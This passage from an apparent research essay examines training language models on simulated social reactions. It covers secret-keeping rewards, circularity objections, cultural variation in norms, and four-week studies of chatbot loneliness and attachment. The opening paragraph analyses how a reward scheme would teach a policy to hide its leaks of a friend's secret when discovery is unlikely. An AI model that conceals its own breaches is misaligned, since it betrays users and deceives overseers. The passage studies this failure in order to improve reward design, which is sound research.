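But the calculation depends on Dana finding out. If she does only one time in ten, the expected loss is 0.02 per episode, and the losses take 36 episodes to outweigh the gain. If Nina persuades Omar to keep quiet, the loss may never come. A policy trained on these rewards would learn to keep secrets when leaks are likely to be discovered, and to hide its leaks when they aren't.

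A developer could instead show the conversation to a simulated Dana and add her reaction to the reward. This removes the advantage of hiding the leak, but the reward may still favor telling Omar. If keeping the secret leaves Dana's relationship score at 0 and telling lowers it to −5, the worst possible value, the rescaled loss is 0.5. Telling Omar would still score 0.2 higher than keeping the secret unless Dana's reaction were given more weight than his. Someone has to choose that weight, and in doing so they already decide much of the norm that the training was meant to teach.

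Earp and colleagues model norms as ways of achieving mutual benefit and avoiding conflict. If that is all norms are, the reactions of everyone affected are good evidence, provided the simulation runs long enough. They contrast this with the view from inside a relationship, where people also recognize rights and duties toward each other. On that view, Nina owes Dana her silence even if Dana never learns of the leak and everyone else is happier for it. A reaction reveals such a breach only if the person reacting already knows what Nina owed.

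### Can a simulator teach anything new?

The need to know the norm beforehand raises a more general objection, that learning norms from simulated reactions would be circular. A simulated friend's reactions come from its training data and its prompt, so it can't react to a breach of a norm that appears in neither. If the norm does appear in either, the developer could apparently write it down as a rule and skip the simulation.

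The objection is right about where the norms come from, but a model can know a norm and still fail to act on it. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy on common-sense moral questions was 86% both before and after SOTOPIA-RL training, yet the training made the model worse at keeping secrets. A model can tell from a moral question that it has to make a moral judgment, but it gets no such cue from a conversation with a worried friend. A rule such as "keep your friends' secrets" also doesn't settle how to refuse Omar without making him feel shut out, or whether to refuse at all if Dana has said she plans to hurt herself. Practice with many variations can teach a model when a norm applies, when another consideration overrides it, and how to follow it without needless harm.

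The shopping experiment supports this reply. In their theoretical analysis, Liang and colleagues find that showing the evaluator simulated outcomes helps even when the outcomes come from the assistant's own model of the world. The assistant gains no new knowledge, but it improves because the evaluator no longer has to rely on expectations that the assistant has just inflated. Similarly, a language model may have learned that betrayed friends lose trust, yet give a high score to a conversation in which the betrayal sounds kind. Simulating the loss of trust makes the score reflect what the model has learned.

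Researchers have trained models on simulated social feedback since 2023. *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called Stable Alignment. Liu, Yang and colleagues observed that people reach shared value judgments by interacting, while language models learn from text in isolation. They built a simulated society in which models get feedback on their answers from other models, then trained a model on the record of those exchanges. Training has three stages: imitation, self-criticism and realignment. Stable Alignment outperformed existing methods on six alignment benchmarks.

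*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024) uses the idea to deal more directly with the problem of when a rule applies. General rules written in advance can be hard to apply to a particular case, so the model simulates the social effects of its reply, uses them to write a criticism specific to that situation, and then corrects the reply. The paper also points out that the ratings in Stable Alignment came from GPT models, so the peer feedback in Stable Alignment passed on the judgments of an existing model. That training was useful, but it was circular in the way the objection predicts.

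Neither method trains conduct within a continuing relationship. The survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) rightly traces training on conversations between characters with different social roles back to Stable Alignment. But Stable Alignment is meant to teach shared values, while the role-based training teaches characters to reach their own goals, which Nina could do by betraying Dana.

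A fair test of the reply to circularity would use pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact, like those Kang and colleagues use for coordination. In one version, Dana's secret is an illness she wants to deal with privately. In the other, she is in danger and Omar can help. A model that keeps the secret in both versions has learned only the rule, while one that tells Omar in both has learned only to please him. If training with simulated reactions improved conduct in both versions more than training on the written rule did, the model would have learned something from the interaction that it could not learn from the rule alone.

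### Whose norms?

Even if training works, the model learns the norms of particular people. Earp and colleagues suggest that every society needs norms for care, transaction, hierarchy and mating, but that societies differ in which relationships those norms govern, how strongly, and what counts as following them. Neighbors in a rural Chinese farming community may look after each other without keeping track of who owes what, while neighbors in a big-city apartment building may expect much less care and prefer to repay what they owe. Norms also change. In recent decades, doctors have moved from telling patients what is best toward deciding with them, so a simulated patient based on old recordings might defer too much.

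Averaging hides these differences. Suppose a neighbor lends the policy's character some tools and spends an afternoon helping with a repair. Half of the simulated neighbors don't keep accounts and half do. These are invented relationship scores:

| What the character does afterward | Neighbor who doesn't keep accounts | Neighbor who does | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers payment the same day | −3 | 3 | 0 |
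| Returns the favor when a need arises | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Sends a friendly thank-you note | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A policy that can't tell the neighbors apart learns to send the note, which is best on average but ideal for neither neighbor. If it can recognize them from what they say, it can average 3. If the simulator plays only an average neighbor, who gives each action its average score, training doesn't reward the policy for finding out what kind of neighbor it has. Making the simulated neighbors more varied helps only if their reactions differ in the right ways. The experiments with Indian and Kenyan customers showed that a name and a home town in the prompt don't ensure this.

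Sources of human judgment can also be narrow. Cheng and colleagues took their human baseline from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, and they acknowledge that it probably reflects American norms. A simulator trained on the same sources would learn what those writers consider an acceptable apology.

Another problem is that people may not want an AI friend or teacher to follow the norms for a human one. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, by Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, asked 432 US adults to imagine the world in ten years and rate how the two parties should behave in seven kinds of relationship, either between two humans or between a human and a superintelligent AI. Participants often resisted applying norms of care and romance to relationships with an AI, even where they strongly endorsed those norms between humans. They also wanted the human to have at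 least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship. A human student, for example, would have as much authority as an AI teacher.

A model that practiced being a teacher in SOTOPIA could therefore learn to give instructions in a way that people accept from a human teacher but not from an AI. The survey covers only what Americans expect of an imagined future AI, and expectations may change once people use one. But the survey results are a reason to train a model in its own role, with simulated users who know they are talking to an AI.

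The company that provides the AI also has a stake in which norms it follows. Earp and colleagues compare the provider to parents who hire a nanny. Parents care about their child, so they would try to prepare the child if the nanny had to leave. A provider has no such built-in concern for its users and often profits from keeping them engaged. When an update stopped the companion app Replika from reciprocating sexual advances, the provider changed the norms of existing relationships from outside. A developer who sets the weights in a reward has the same kind of power, and simulated users can't object unless the developer asks for their objections and counts them.

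### What twenty turns can't show

Some effects of a relationship take weeks to appear, but most simulated conversations last only five to 20 turns. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

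People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialized less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The study can't show that chatting made people lonelier, because it had no group without a chatbot and participants chose how long to chat, so growing loneliness may have led to longer use. But it did measure changes that wouldn't appear in any single conversation.

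The comparison of text and voice is more worrying for anyone who rewards supportive replies, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. Classifiers labeled 47% of the text chatbot's messages as empathetic, compared with 29% for the neutral voice. But at equal usage, text users were more emotionally dependent and slightly lonelier than neutral voice users. Text and voice differ in many other ways, so empathy may not be the cause. Still, a judge that scored each message for empathy would have rated the text chatbot higher despite its worse results.

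In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior, such as expressing emotion, claiming personal experiences or showing investment in the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of this direction to make five versions of a chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

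In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations, which the researchers used as a sign of attachment, rose for everyone and rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People felt less understood by the chatbot over time, and the month of use had no discernible benefit for their mental or social health.

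A simulator that perfectly reproduced the first session would therefore still overestimate how much people will like such a chatbot later, and it would miss the attachment. Kirk and colleagues draw the same conclusion about training on people's short-term preferences.

A user's relationship with a chatbot can also change within a few weeks. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 users of AI companions a new, generic chatbot, and by the third week the users saw it much as they saw their own companions. People who aren't used to AI companions might respond differently. But the norms that suit a first conversation may no longer suit the same user a month later, and a model trained only on first conversations gets no practice in noticing the change.

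The results of Kirk and colleagues could be used to test simulators of longer relationships. A developer could run simulated users through 20 sessions with warm and cold chatbots, and check whether the warm chatbots' advantage in engagement shrinks from about 11 points to 4 while attachment grows. If the simulated users find the warm chatbots as appealing at the end as they did on the first day, their reactions can't teach a model how it should treat someone who keeps coming back.
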